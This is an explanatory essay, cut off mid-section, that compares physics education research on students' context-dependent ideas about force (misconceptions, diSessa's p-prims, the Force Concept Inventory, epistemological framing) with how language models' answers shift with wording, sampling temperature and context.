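# Do language models hold beliefs or fragments? A comparison with how physics students' ideas depend on context

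## What does it mean for an answer to depend on how the question is asked?

A ball thrown straight up is a standard example in research on how people learn physics, because physicists and beginners tend to explain its flight differently. In the Newtonian account, gravity is the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand, apart from air resistance. Gravity slows the ball to a stop at the top, then speeds it up on the way down. Many students describe two forces, gravity and an upward force that the hand gives the ball. They say this upward force is stronger than gravity at first, fades as the ball climbs, balances gravity at the top and then becomes weaker than gravity, so the ball falls. The education researcher Andrea diSessa (2014), in *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, treats the students' account as mistaken but not foolish, because the rising ball does have upward momentum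 that shrinks as it climbs.

The same student may give the one-force account and then, minutes later, the two-force account if a new question draws attention to a different part of the flight. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also change their answers with the wording of a question, the scenario it describes and the earlier conversation. In both cases, the answers could come from a belief or from many small pieces of knowledge that different questions bring out. Education researchers have debated which is true of students since the 1980s, and they have devised experiments that can also be run on a model.

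### Misconceptions, and a test built to find them

In the mid-1970s researchers began to collect wrong answers like the two-force account, and by 1988 a bibliography of such studies had hundreds of entries. They usually called what they found "misconceptions". On this view, a wrong answer shows a false belief that the student formed before the lesson, holds firmly and applies wherever it is relevant. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (Wells, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition by the physics education researcher Rachel Scherr, under which students' ideas are "determinant, coherent, context-independent, stable, and rigid". Some researchers went further and credited beginners with an entire theory of motion. If they are right, a teacher has little choice but to persuade students to replace the old belief with the new one.

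DiSessa's alternative, knowledge in pieces, treats intuitive knowledge as a large, loosely organised system of small ideas, each of which people use in some contexts and not in others. *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"* (diSessa, 2018) explains this view for non-specialists. On this view, a student may put the two-force story together on the spot because a question about the top of the flight suggests balance, and it would be wrong to say that she "believes" the idea behind it.

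Much of the evidence comes from a single test, the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) published it in *Force Concept Inventory* as a set of multiple-choice questions about force and motion that students can answer without calculation. It had 29 questions at first and has had 30 since 1995, according to PhysPort's guide for physics teachers, *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*. Distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, are often written only to look plausible, but those in the FCI are common student ideas. The designers took many of them from answers that students had given in their own words. Hestenes and colleagues list 28 misconceptions and match them to the options that suggest them, so a teacher learns more from a wrong choice than from a right one.

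The question about the ball has five options, including one that names gravity alone and three that include an upward force that fades. In *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Chrysostomou, Carleschi and colleagues (2021) gave the test to 353 students in six introductory courses at the University of Johannesburg. Across all the courses, 24% chose gravity alone and 68% chose one of the three with a fading upward force.

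The figures differ for other groups of students. In 1982 John Clement asked university students to draw the forces on a tossed coin halfway up. About 75% drew an upward arrow, even after a course in mechanics. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021) recount in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics* that many explained the arrow with phrases such as "force of the throw". For *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2022) gave a lightly edited version of the question to 644 American students, also after teaching on forces, and found such arrows less often in every sample. These students' courses drew on four decades of research into this error, so better teaching may explain the difference, but the researchers could not establish this.

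A single wrong answer on the FCI fits either view of students' ideas. Hestenes and colleagues meant the test as "a probe of belief systems", but they warned against giving great weight to any one question. They also described everyday beliefs about force as vague, with meanings that change with the situation. A student who picks an answer that includes a fading upward force may already hold that theory, or the question may have led her to it.

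### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each possible next token. The computation depends on billions of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* outlines the two main stages in which developers set these weights. In pre-training, they adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check.

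Pretraining and post-training both affect how a model answers a question about a ball. The internet text used in pretraining contains textbook physics alongside many people's wrong guesses. Post-training then favours answers people approve of, and people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It contains the user's prompt, any earlier conversation, and any instructions from the company that runs the service. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any difference between two of its answers comes from the text in the window or from chance.

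The answer depends partly on chance because the program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the candidates. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and one is four times as probable as the other at T = 1 (80% against 20%), it is sixteen times as probable at T = 0.5 (94% against 6%) and only twice as probable at T = 2 (67% against 33%). As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Each token joins the context window before the model computes the next one, so an early draw can determine what the rest of the reply says. For example, an answer that begins "Two forces act"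 will probably go on to name a second force.

Developers train many recent models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This training has improved results most clearly in mathematics, programming and science. The steps also give a model a chance to correct an early mistake before it answers. But in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed inconsistent outputs, including for identical inputs, among the weaknesses of current systems.

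When we have only a model's replies, it is safer to speak of its stated beliefs, meaning what it states to be true in reply to a prompt. The term assumes nothing about what lies behind the reply. People's statements and beliefs can also differ. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers someone who sincerely endorses a claim every time she thinks about it, but whose decisions, reactions and passing remarks go against it. He regards her as an in-between case, in which it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. Models require even more care, because a prompt that asks for a ten-year-old's answer may well bring out the two-force account, and nobody would conclude from this that the model takes that account to be true.

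### Five ways to ask again

A second answer helps distinguish a belief from a passing response only if we know what changed between the two questions. The second question may repeat the first exactly, reword it, use a new response format, apply the same principle to a new scenario, or be asked in a new social setting. Someone with a coherent theory of motion, right or wrong, should give the same answer in the first four cases, apart from occasional slips. A new social setting may change what a person says without changing what they believe.

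Students often change their answers even when the same question is repeated exactly. Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011), in *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, gave the FCI twice within a week to 100 students at a college in Montreal, with no teaching of mechanics in between. The average score hardly moved, from 46.9% to 48.5%, and the students kept nearly the same ranking (the correlation between the two scores was 0.89). Yet 31% of the individual answers changed, or more than nine of the thirty questions for the average student. Students had an 82% chance of repeating a right answer and a 57% chance of repeating the same wrong one. Davenport (2008), in *The Reliability of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation*, studied a similar test, the FMCE, and left four weeks between sittings. Introductory students answered only about 60% of the questions the same way.

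Lasry and colleagues suggest that a student's probability of choosing each option stays constant, because the same question activates a similar set of small ideas each time. Almost the same description would fit a language model at a moderate temperature. But the figures could also simply mean that students hold some answers firmly and half guess at the rest.

A rewording keeps the question logically the same, as when "What forces act on the ball on its way up?" becomes "On its way up, what is pushing or pulling on the ball?" If the answers differ, the difference is a framing effect. PhysPort lists a version of the FCI that Jane Jackson rewrote for ninth-graders in simpler English, with more pictures and the same concepts. Rewording a question without changing its meaning is hard. Hestenes interviewed 16 graduate students about the test and found that ten had real trouble with the English,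 mostly because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. The designers dropped two questions that readers misread more often than not.

Two questions are sometimes equivalent only because a theory connects them. The Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE) includes questions about the force on a tossed coin and about the coin's acceleration. According to Newton's second law, the force and the acceleration have the same direction, but a student who has not learned the law can choose different directions for them without contradicting herself.

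A student can answer the same question by picking an option from a list, writing an answer, giving the probability that gravity acts alone, or betting on it. These replies should be consistent. Someone who puts that probability at 90% should also pick gravity alone from the list, and should take an even bet on it unless she dislikes betting. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, compared four FCI questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. About the same share of students answered correctly in each format, but a significant share of the open-ended answers matched none of the printed options. A list of distractors can therefore make students look more alike than they are, because anyone whose own idea is missing has to choose a similar one.

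Researchers call two questions isomorphic when they test the same physics in different scenarios, such as one with a ball and one with a juggler's club. Stewart, Griffin and Stewart (2007), in *Context sensitivity in the force concept inventory*, gave 647 students at the University of Arkansas the FCI and ten questions with altered contexts. Changing the context shifted average results on individual questions by between −3% and 10%. Many individual answers may have changed despite these small average shifts, since many of the Montreal students' answers changed while their average stayed steady.

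Another problem is that the physicist decides which scenarios fall under "the same principle". The common beliefs that Hestenes and colleagues list include that only active agents exert forces and that obstacles such as chairs and walls just get in the way. A student who believes this will say that a hand holding up a book exerts a force on it but a table doesn't. A physicist would call her answers inconsistent, even though she is applying her own beliefs consistently.

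The social setting includes pressure from a questioner, a role that someone asks the respondent to take, and their earlier exchanges. McCaskey, Dancy and Elby (2003), in *Effects on assessment caused by splits between belief and understanding*, had students take the FCI as usual, then go through it again and mark both the answer they really believed and the answer they thought a scientist would give. The two differed on many questions. Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2013), in *Gender gap on concept inventories in physics*, report that women averaged 8.1 such splits and men 4.6. However, the women's scores for the two sets of answers differed by only about 3%, so on balance the splits were not cases of a student believing a wrong answer while correctly identifying the scientist's.

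A student who marks the fading force as her own view and gravity alone as the scientist's has answered two different questions, so her marks don't show a change of mind. It is harder to tell whether a language model has changed its answer to the same question or answered a different one, because a user's insistence, a role and a new wording all reach the model as text in the context window. Anyone comparing two replies has to judge whether the second prompt still asked for the model's own answer or for somebody else's.

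## What are the small ideas, and what switches them on?

The story of the fading upward force is made up of at least four smaller ideas, which diSessa (2002) names in *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea*. Force as mover is the idea that things go in the direction you push them. Dying away is the idea that a motion fades after something sets it going, like the sound of a struck bell. Dynamic balance is the idea that two efforts can cancel out, as when two equally strong people push against each other. Overcoming is the idea that if one of two opposed efforts weakens, the other takes over. None of these ideas is specifically about tossed balls, and people have them before they study physics.

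All four are phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. Sherin (2006) explains the name in *Common Sense Clarified*. The ideas are phenomenological because they come from experience, such as years of pushing and lifting things, and because people then see them at work in new events. They are primitive because explanations stop at them. DiSessa asked people why a vacuum cleaner whines at a higher pitch when a hand covers the nozzle, and some said that the machine has to work harder. That answer rests on the idea that more effort gives more result and more resistance gives less, and the explanation goes no deeper. DiSessa named this idea Ohm's p-prim, after the law that relates voltage, resistance and electric current.

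DiSessa estimates that people have hundreds or thousands of p-prims, which are only loosely connected. People feel that an event needs no explanation if it fits a p-prim, and they are surprised if it fits none. Some p-prims apply to people as well as to objects, so they are broader than anything in Newton's physics. For this reason, diSessa warns that intuitive knowledge looks fragmented partly because researchers measure it against Newtonian concepts.

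Other p-prims don't involve force. Many people would say that a book stays on a table because the table holds it up, without thinking that the table pushes on the book. Sherin lists this idea as "supporting", a special case of "blocking". Hestenes and colleagues counted nearly the same idea, that obstacles just get in the way, as a misconception. The choice of label changes what we should expect from a student's next answer, because a p-prim should turn up only where something about the situation brings it to mind.

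### Why a p-prim is not a belief

DiSessa considers it a category error to call a p-prim true or false. "Things go in the direction you push them" gives the right expectation for a pushchair standing on a pavement, but the wrong one for a puck already sliding across ice, which a sideways push only deflects. The idea doesn't specify which cases it covers, so there is no definite claim to confirm or refute.

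He also objects to saying that a person "believes" a p-prim, because this implies that the idea comes to mind whenever it is relevant and that she prefers it to other ways of thinking, including what she has learned in class. Neither is true of p-prims. A student also can't easily examine a p-prim and give it up, as lessons against misconceptions often require, because ordinary language has no agreed names for these ideas and she may not know that she has them. She could also lose something useful by giving them up. Balance is the wrong idea for the forces on a tossed ball at the top of its path, but it applies to the ball's energy, because a rising ball gains as much potential energy as it loses in kinetic energy, if we ignore air resistance.

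This argument relies on a demanding notion of belief. Someone who accepts in-between cases of belief, as Eric Schwitzgebel does, could say that the student partly believes that things go where you push them. That may be a fair description, but a teacher would still need to know which questions bring the idea out. DiSessa's claim also applies only to p-prims. Students have other principles they can state and defend, and "belief" may suit those better.

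### How a situation switches an idea on

DiSessa set out the mechanism most fully in a 1993 paper, *Toward an Epistemology of Physics*, which Sherin summarises. A person notices something, such as the ball's change of direction at the top of its flight, and this feature cues, or activates, a p-prim. Cueing works by recognition, so she sees the event as a conflict between two influences without reasoning her way to that conclusion. The active p-prim then sets off further thoughts. Other p-prims, remembered facts and formal rules may support it or compete with it, and it either stays in use and shapes her answer or drops out.

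Each p-prim has a cuing priority, which is how likely it is to become active given what the person perceives, and a reliability priority, which is how likely it is to stay active after that. DiSessa also modelled p-prims as nodes in a network, joined by links of different weights, and these weights determine both priorities. This scheme loosely resembles attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some parts of its context more influence than others.

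A first-year college student whom diSessa calls J had an idea that came quickly and didn't last. The interviewer showed her a drawing of two large, equal weights hanging from a pulley, with a small extra weight on one side. Nobody used the word "balance", but the drawing was symmetrical. J said that the side with the extra weight would probably go down and then come to rest. Her answer fits a p-prim that diSessa calls generalised springiness, in which a disturbance shifts a balanced system by an amount that depends on its size. When the interviewer asked why the weights would stop, J said instead, correctly, that they would keep going slowly all the way down. Asked what had changed her mind, she said only that her first answer made no sense and that she didn't know why she had given it.

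This episode is what we would expect of an idea with a high cuing priority and a low reliability priority, though diSessa does not apply the two priorities to it. The drawing brought the idea up at once, and J gave it up after one "why". DiSessa rejects the possibility that J took the question as a hint and hid an idea she still held, because that would be inconsistent with the rest of her interviews.

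The difference between the two priorities affects what a test can measure. Suppose a drawing cues one idea in 90% of students, but only 20% of those students keep it after some thought. The idea will shape 90% of first answers and 18% of considered ones. Suppose the same drawing cues a second idea in only 25% of students, but 90% of those students keep it. The second idea will shape about 23% of considered answers, more than the first, although a teacher who heard only first answers would think it much less important.

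### J and K

The interviewer also asked J what happens when you toss a ball into the air. DiSessa reports that J answered fluently and correctly, saying that gravity is the only force once the ball has left the hand. The interviewer then asked what happens at the peak of the toss, to see whether the turning point would make her think of balancing and overcoming.

J began to rebuild her account instead of answering directly. First she added air resistance, which she said grows stronger until the ball stops. Next she added an upward force that equals gravity at the top, so that the ball is "in equilibrium for a second". She then needed a source for this force and decided that it came from the hand and could last only a limited time. Finally she stopped treating air resistance as the opposing force and settled on the two-force account, in which the upward force acts against gravity. She had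 moved from the textbook account to this one in a few minutes.

DiSessa points out that other researchers had presented the same two-force account as a deeply held intuitive theory of motion. J did not seem to have it when the interview started. She put it together from force as mover, dynamic balance, overcoming and dying away, after a question made two of them stand out. Her account may still count as a theory once complete, but the recording shows how such a theory can form on the spot.

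Over the next four sessions, the interviewer returned to the toss and criticized J's explanation more and more directly, asking, for example, how the upward force could balance gravity at the peak if it had gone by then. In the last two sessions, the interviewer stopped being neutral and took J through computer-based lessons on force and motion, which included the one-force account of the toss. J then explained the toss again, correctly and more carefully than the first time. But when the interviewer asked her to leave out a side remark about the conservation of energy, she went back to two forces. After the interviews, J said she knew other people would think she had described the toss in two different ways and might judge the balancing version wrong, but to her both were the same explanation.

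Another student in the study, K, began with the two-force account. The interviewer directed her attention to parts of the toss in much the same way, and K rebuilt her account too, but in the opposite direction, concluding that gravity was the only force. She said she had changed her mind and explained why. She did not return to the two-force account in the rest of her interviews.

A test that recorded only first answers would have marked J as right and K as wrong. DiSessa concludes that it would have misclassified both. K could correct her own understanding and keep it correct, while J kept switching between two accounts for months, despite direct teaching. Tests before and after the lessons would probably have missed the switching too, because J could give a correct answer both times.

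Two students cannot show how common either pattern is. In *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, diSessa (2017) says that case studies are good for discovering mechanisms and proving that something can happen, but very unlikely to settle how general it is. J's case is enough to refute the claim that anyone who gives the two-force account must have had it all along. K's interviews are weaker evidence for knowledge in pieces, because a student who held a false belief, noticed a problem with it and dropped it would have behaved the same way.

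The method also raises a worry, because the interviewer kept returning to the same ball, and a student may take repeated questions as a sign that she should say something new. In *An interactional analysis of clinical interviewing*, diSessa (2007) argues that researchers need not distrust such interviews in advance, because they can examine the record to determine what sort of exchange took place. J's case gives this view some support. Pressure to change her answer would explain why she left the one-force account, but would less easily explain why she returned to the two-force account after being taught that it was wrong.

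P-prims explain only part of the difference between the two students. Both thought of balancing, but J was far more committed to it. DiSessa adds that J, unlike K, had an unusual and often unhelpful view of what physics knowledge is. Other researchers have since studied how epistemological framing, a student's sense of what kind of activity is going on, also influences which ideas she uses.

### From small ideas to a physicist's concept

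DiSessa describes learning as reorganising ideas rather than replacing wrong ones with right ones. Students keep their p-prims but come to use them in different situations, as the cuing and reliability priorities shift. To explain why a book stays on a table, for example, a physicist relies much less on blocking and much more on ideas about forces. P-prims also stop serving as final explanations, because physics requires a reason that one can state.

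Sherin watched five pairs of university students, all in their third semester of physics, solve problems at a whiteboard. One problem asked which goes farther when a heavy block and a light block start sliding across a table at the same speed. Two students, Alan and Bob, had conflicting intuitions. One was that the heavy block should stop sooner because more friction acts on it. The other was that it should go farther because heavy things are harder to stop. They resolved the conflict with algebra. The force of friction is μmg, where μ measures how rough the contact is, m is the mass and g is the strength of gravity. By Newton's second law, this force equals ma, so the mass cancels and the block slows at the rate a = μg. Both blocks therefore stop after the same distance.

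The result surprised Bob, who then decided that it shouldn't have. He said he had first thought of the extra friction and forgotten that a boulder takes a harder push to stop than a pebble. Sherin suggests that an episode like this may slightly raise the priority of the neglected idea, so that Bob will think of it sooner next time. This is speculation about a change too small to observe in one session, but it shows how calculation could train intuition even if nobody tells a student that her intuition is false.

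In *Conceptual Change and Developmental Teaching*, diSessa (2023) writes that the name "knowledge in pieces" came mainly from p-prims, but the theory includes other kinds of knowledge to explain how pieces become working scientific concepts. The best developed of these is the coordination class. In *What changes in conceptual change?*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) define it as a systematic collection of strategies for reading a certain type of information out of the world. They introduced the term because they found "concept" too vague to describe what changes when a student learns. We can name a task, such as telling living things from other things, but naming it does not show that a single mental structure performs it.

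A coordination class has two parts. Readout strategies pick up relevant facts from a situation, and a set of inferences, called the causal net, turns those facts into the information the person wants. DiSessa illustrates the difference with Jean Piaget's studies of how children judge time. A red train and a slower blue train leave a station together. The red train stops first, and the blue train runs on for a while but stops before catching up. Some children say that the red train ran for longer. They can correctly report that the blue train was still moving when the red one stopped, so their readout is sound. Their mistake is to infer a longer time from a greater distance, which works for one train but fails for two trains at different speeds.

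A student who has the concept of force in this sense can find the forces on a tossed ball, a book on a table and a spaceship in orbit. The span of her concept is the range of situations in which it works. Different situations call for different strategies, and conceptual alignment requires all of them to give the same reading of the same information.

DiSessa gives an example of limited span from Joseph Wagner's research on statistics. M, a first-year student, had learned with some difficulty that the share of heads comes closer to 50% in a large number of coin tosses than in a small one. Wagner then showed her a spinner with seven blue segments and three green ones, and asked whether more spins or fewer would give a better chance of landing on blue between 40% and 60% of the time. M said that it made no difference, because the spinner was not like the coins. Fewer spins are better, because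 large samples cluster around 70%. The chance of a result between 40% and 60% is about 34% with ten spins and about 2% with a hundred. M was surprised when the results of a computer simulation piled up around 70%, but she began to reason correctly about the spinner afterwards. She already knew the principle before the simulation but had no way of seeing that it applied to the spinner.

Conceptual alignment can fail even when a student has a suitable principle and has just used it. J knew that if one object pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard, and she used this rule to explain that a chair pushes up on the person sitting in it. DiSessa reports that when the interviewer pushed a book across a table, J agreed that the book pushed back on the interviewer's finger and that friction from the table pushed back on the book. The same rule implies that the book pushed forward on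 the table, but she denied this.

The interviewer then put a sheet of paper under the book, so that the paper moved along with it. J had often defended the principle that wherever there is motion there is a force. The principle is false in Newtonian physics, but here it would have led her to the right answer, that the book exerts a force on the paper. Instead, she said the book was just sliding and bringing the paper with it. DiSessa attributes this to another p-prim, "contact conveys motion", which also makes it seem natural that a box in a wagon moves with the wagon. If contact is enough to explain the motion, there is no need to look for a force. So J did not use even a principle she could state and was committed to, the best candidate for a belief in her interviews, when she had an easier explanation from a p-prim.

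More training does not always make students' answers more consistent. In an experiment by Dufresne and colleagues that diSessa recounts, university students watched simulations of a ball on a track that dips and then returns to its original height, and chose the motion that looked most realistic. Engineering students chose correctly. The researchers then showed the same motions next to a second ball rolling at constant speed on a flat track. Social science students hardly changed their judgements, but the engineers switched to a motion that nobody had thought realistic before. Interviews showed that the engineers were now comparing the two balls and expecting them to tie. They had learned that balance is important in physics, but not yet exactly what balances.

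Conceptual alignment requires people to get the same reading in every situation, but their methods can vary. DiSessa cites a study by Smith of students who had mastered fractions. They used many different strategies, each suited to the numbers in the problem, and rarely used the general methods they had been taught unless nothing else worked. Reasoning that depends this heavily on context is therefore no sign of a missing concept, as long as the answers agree.

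### Can the theory say in advance which idea will come up?

With hundreds or thousands of p-prims to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find one that fits an answer after hearing it. DiSessa concedes part of the problem when he writes that the properties of p-prims "explain (if not predict)" many details of J's answer about the pulley. But the same chapter also says that a good analysis of thinking should predict what happens and rule out what does not, and by that standard the theory is incomplete. Stella Vosniadou's framework theory, which attributes a few broad presuppositions to beginners, is easier to test because it predicts similar answers across many situations.

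DiSessa replies with a methodological rule he calls the principle of invariance. If researchers have described a p-prim correctly, including the situations that cue it, people should use it in every situation that fits the description. If they don't, the description is wrong. This rule risks circularity, because a researcher can save any description by adding an exception for each case that fails.

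However, a description also has implications for other answers, so it can be partly tested against them. If J had kept to generalised springiness, she should have said that a heavier extra weight would pull the pulley farther down, and perhaps that the pulley would return to level without it. If she had denied this, diSessa would have had to give up his reading of her answer. But this test requires several answers from the same person. DiSessa says that you can't tell from a single occurrence of an idea which conditions typically activate it.

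Researchers can sometimes predict which ideas a question will bring out. The interviewer expected a question about the peak of the toss to bring out balancing and overcoming in J, and it did. In Sherin's study of the sliding blocks, the intuition about friction always came first, and three of the five pairs did not think of the other intuition without prompting. That order is a rough measure of cuing priority, and it is a reason to expect the same order from the next pair of students.

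Predictions about individuals are harder. K moved towards the right answer under the same sort of questioning that had led J away from it. *Reasoning Through Instructional Analogies*, a study of interviews with three students, offers one explanation. It describes people as accepting or rejecting an explanation according to how strongly they are convinced of the basic idea behind it and how well that idea fits the case. The situation determines only the fit, so to predict what J will say, a researcher also needs a record of what J has found convincing before.

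Experiments can still test whether students hold misconceptions or finer, context-dependent ideas. *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* derives different predictions about students' behaviour from the two views, and reports pilot studies to show that a full set of experiments is feasible. To avoid circularity, researchers would have to fix their description of each idea and what cues it before they see the answers they want to predict.

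## How does a student's sense of the task change which ideas are used?

DiSessa attributed part of the difference between J and K to J's unusual view of what physics knowledge is. David Hammer, Andrew Elby, Rachel Scherr and Edward Redish, physics education researchers who worked together at the University of Maryland, included such influences in their resources account. They agree with diSessa that people reason with many small ideas that situations activate. They add that some of these ideas are about knowledge itself, such as whether to look up an answer or work it out, and that a student's sense of what she is supposed to be doing affects which physics ideas she uses.

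A resource is any piece of knowledge or reasoning that a context can activate, from something as small as a p-prim to a group of ideas that almost always come to mind together. In *A Theoretical Framework for Physics Education Research*, Redish describes two levels of thinking. At the lower level, ideas bring up other ideas by association. At the upper level, which he calls control, a person's expectations turn some of these associations on and others off.

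### The same rule applied to different things

Many students say that summer is hotter than winter because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Teachers often conclude that these students picture the Earth's orbit as a stretched oval. Redish accepts that some may, but he thinks others search for a relevant idea and find "closer is stronger". That idea works for someone warming her hands at a fire, but it can't explain the northern summer, because the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January. Summer is hotter largely because sunlight arrives more directly, and Redish thinks students have other ideas that would help them understand this. Asking students to draw the orbit before anyone mentions the seasons would help show which of them already pictured a stretched oval.

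Redish separates an answer like this into a reasoning primitive and a mapping. The reasoning primitive is an abstract rule, here that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. The mapping applies the rule to a particular case, with the Sun as the source and summer heat as the effect. DiSessa's list of p-prims may run to thousands, but a fairly small number of abstract rules could produce them all through different mappings. Redish concedes that direct evidence for the two parts is hard to get, because people rarely notice that they are mapping.

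One student did notice this in an interview with the researcher Michael Loverude. The student had to predict what would happen to the water in two containers of different sizes after someone opened a clamp on the tube between them. The student expected an equilibrium but could not decide whether the volumes or the heights would become equal, and hesitantly chose the volumes. The student said this was not really reasoning, just asking "what are the ways things could be equal?" Water settles at equal heights, so the student was right to expect a balance but applied the idea to the wrong quantity.

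### Associations and expectations

A problem that Mel Sabella gave to physics students shows how associations can keep students from using a helpful idea. A hand pushes a 1 kg block with a steady force of 2 N over a distance of 2 m. Only the second metre has friction, and the block starts and ends at rest. The last part asks for the coefficient of friction, μ. The quickest method uses energy. The hand does 2 N × 2 m = 4 J of work, and friction has to remove all of it in the second metre. So μmg × 1 m = 4 J, which makes μ about 0.41.

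The earlier parts of the problem were about forces. Redish reports that some graduate students kept thinking about forces and could not use what they knew about energy. Introductory students did significantly better, and used energy much more often, when Sabella left out two of the earlier parts. The deleted parts had only made other ideas more active, without contradicting the energy method.

The sociologist Erving Goffman held that people entering any situation implicitly answer the question "What is it that's going on here?" Epistemological framing is the part of a student's answer that concerns knowledge, including what counts as knowing something in this class and how she is meant to find it out. Redish has seen students open their notes and textbooks when told to "make a prediction." They could have guessed, but they assumed the task was to find the official answer.

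Such an assumption can lead students to a wrong answer. *Language of physics, language of math* (Redish and Kuo, 2014) describes an electricity quiz that Redish gave to nearly 200 students. A force F acts on a small charge q, so the electric field at that point is E = F/q. The students had to say what the field would be if a charge of −3q replaced q. More than half chose −E/3, which comes from putting −3q into the formula and leaving F unchanged. But the force also depends on the charge and becomes −3F, so the field is still −3F/(−3q) = E.

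In the discussion afterwards, many students could quote the rule that the field does not depend on the charge used to measure it. Most of those who got the question wrong had not thought of the rule, because they had treated the question as an algebra exercise. Quoting a rule is weak evidence of understanding it, so some of these students may have lacked more than the right epistemological framing. Still, a teacher who restated the rule would be telling many of them something they could already recite.

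Students also bring such expectations to practical work. Smith, Stein and Holmes, in *Surprise! Shifting students away from model-verifying frames in physics labs*, studied a first lab session at Cornell University in which students test a simple model of a pendulum. The session is meant to get students to notice that the model breaks down once their measurements are good enough. Students often thought the task was to confirm the model, which made this harder to notice.

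### What students say before and after a shift

Jonathan Tuminaro filmed a group of students working on a problem about three electric charges in a row, each a distance d from the next. The first two are fixed. The third is free to move but stays where it is, so the forces on it must cancel. The students had to find the first charge, given that the middle one is q.

The students began with everyday ideas. Joyce asked how the first charge could repel the third "when it's got this charge in the middle". Electric forces do not stop at an intervening charge, and Redish attributes her question to the p-prim of blocking. Karen replied that the first charge could still have an effect if it was bigger, which is the p-prim of overcoming. The group then reasoned that the first charge was twice as far away as the middle one, so it had to be twice as large and opposite in sign, or −2q. A teaching assistant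 suggested a diagram, which helped them agree about directions but did not change their factor of two.

Karen then remembered a similar problem and proposed using Coulomb's law, under which electric force falls with the square of the distance. The others ignored her. She tried again later and, with some prompting from the assistant, the group turned to the equation. The forces on the third charge cancel if Q/(2d)² + q/d² = 0, where Q is the first charge, so Q = −4q.

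Redish describes this as a change from "making common sense" to using formal knowledge. Joyce's later remarks show that she knew Coulomb's law, so the group's first answer did not come from ignorance of it. A simpler explanation is that the students forgot about the law until Karen reminded them. The recording does not show whether a new sense of the task or the reminder led the students to use the law, because Karen's suggestion supplied both.

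A change in the opposite direction can help too. Redish retells an episode from Hammer's work in which 13- and 14-year-olds were making a poster about how rocks form and melt. They searched their notes and struggled with the vocabulary, with one student repeatedly saying "Teutonic plates", and they got little done. Their teacher suggested that they start from what they already knew. They began to explain things in their own words, and students who had been silent joined in. This time the teacher's prompt contained no geology, so the episode is better evidence that a student's sense of the task can keep her from using ideas she already has.

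Some students keep to one epistemological framing for months. Redish's example is Jan, whose group had to predict the patch of light that a small bulb would cast through a hole in a card. Another student, Veronica, said that light travels in a straight line, so you only had to imagine looking back through the hole. Jan talked about vectors and polarisation, and said she was trying to make her answer "physics-oriented". Veronica told her that it already was. In six hours of interviews, Jan consistently treated physics as formal knowledge with no connection to common sense. She also showed that she could reason as Veronica did, so a test of what she was able to do would have given a different result from a test of what she usually did.

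### What I believe and what a scientist would say

A multiple-choice test does not tell students which of these questions to answer. When McCaskey and colleagues asked students for both answers on the FCI before their course began, the two often differed. *Gender gap on concept inventories in physics* calls the sample small and recommends repeating the study before drawing firm conclusions.

The two sets of answers earned nearly the same score, so it seems the students expected scientists to disagree with them but rarely knew how. A class average on the FCI would therefore be nearly the same whether students gave their own views or what they thought a scientist would say. Individual answers are harder to interpret, because a student who picks a distractor may be reporting her own view or guessing badly at the scientist's. Similarly, when someone tells a language model to answer as a student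 would, it is hard to tell whose view the answer represents.

In *Comparing and Contrasting Different Methods for Probing Student Epistemology and Epistemological Development*, McCaskey (2009) repeated the exercise but asked students for the answer that made the most sense to them personally. He takes a split to mean that the student does not think she has reconciled her common sense with formal physics. He found that when a course paid attention to this reconciliation, students could come to make sense of ideas that had first seemed counterintuitive. On this reading, a student who can give the right answer may still have to learn how it fits with her common sense.

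Splits also occur in attitudes to physics, but in a different pattern. In *Students know what physicists believe, but they don't agree*, Gray, Adams and colleagues (2008) asked 919 students at the University of Colorado to respond to 42 statements about physics and how to learn it, once for themselves and once as they thought a physicist would. On an average statement, 29% of the students split, giving one answer for themselves and another for a physicist. Even before their first university course, they had a good idea of what physicists would say, and a term of teaching hardly changed it. Their own views were less like a physicist's, and in the course for engineers those views moved further away over the term.

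Some of these splits involve no conflict. One of the statements that divided students most was "I enjoy solving physics problems", and a student who dislikes physics can suppose that physicists like it without contradicting herself. Surveys also record only what students say. Lising points out in *Exploring the Intersections of Personal Epistemology, Public Epistemology, and Affect* that stating a view and acting on it are different contexts, so resources active in one may be inactive in the other. An earlier case study by Lising and Elby described a student who understood well how scientists learn but often did not learn that way herself.

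### Why a pattern of thinking lasts

Students often stick to one explanation for several minutes or longer, which is puzzling if ideas switch on and off so easily. In *Interactional processes for stabilizing conceptual coherences in physics*, Frank and Scherr (2012) propose that ideas, objects and people can keep a pattern of thinking going even without a firm belief.

In a filmed session, four students worked with strips of paper that a moving cart had pulled through a machine. The machine taps dots onto the paper at a steady rate, so the dots are farther apart when the cart moves faster. Each strip had six dots, so all the strips had taken the same time to make, and the longer ones came from faster motion. On a worksheet question about how the times compared, Beth answered, "Obviously, it takes less time to generate the more closely spaced dots." Paul agreed, because the segment was shorter.

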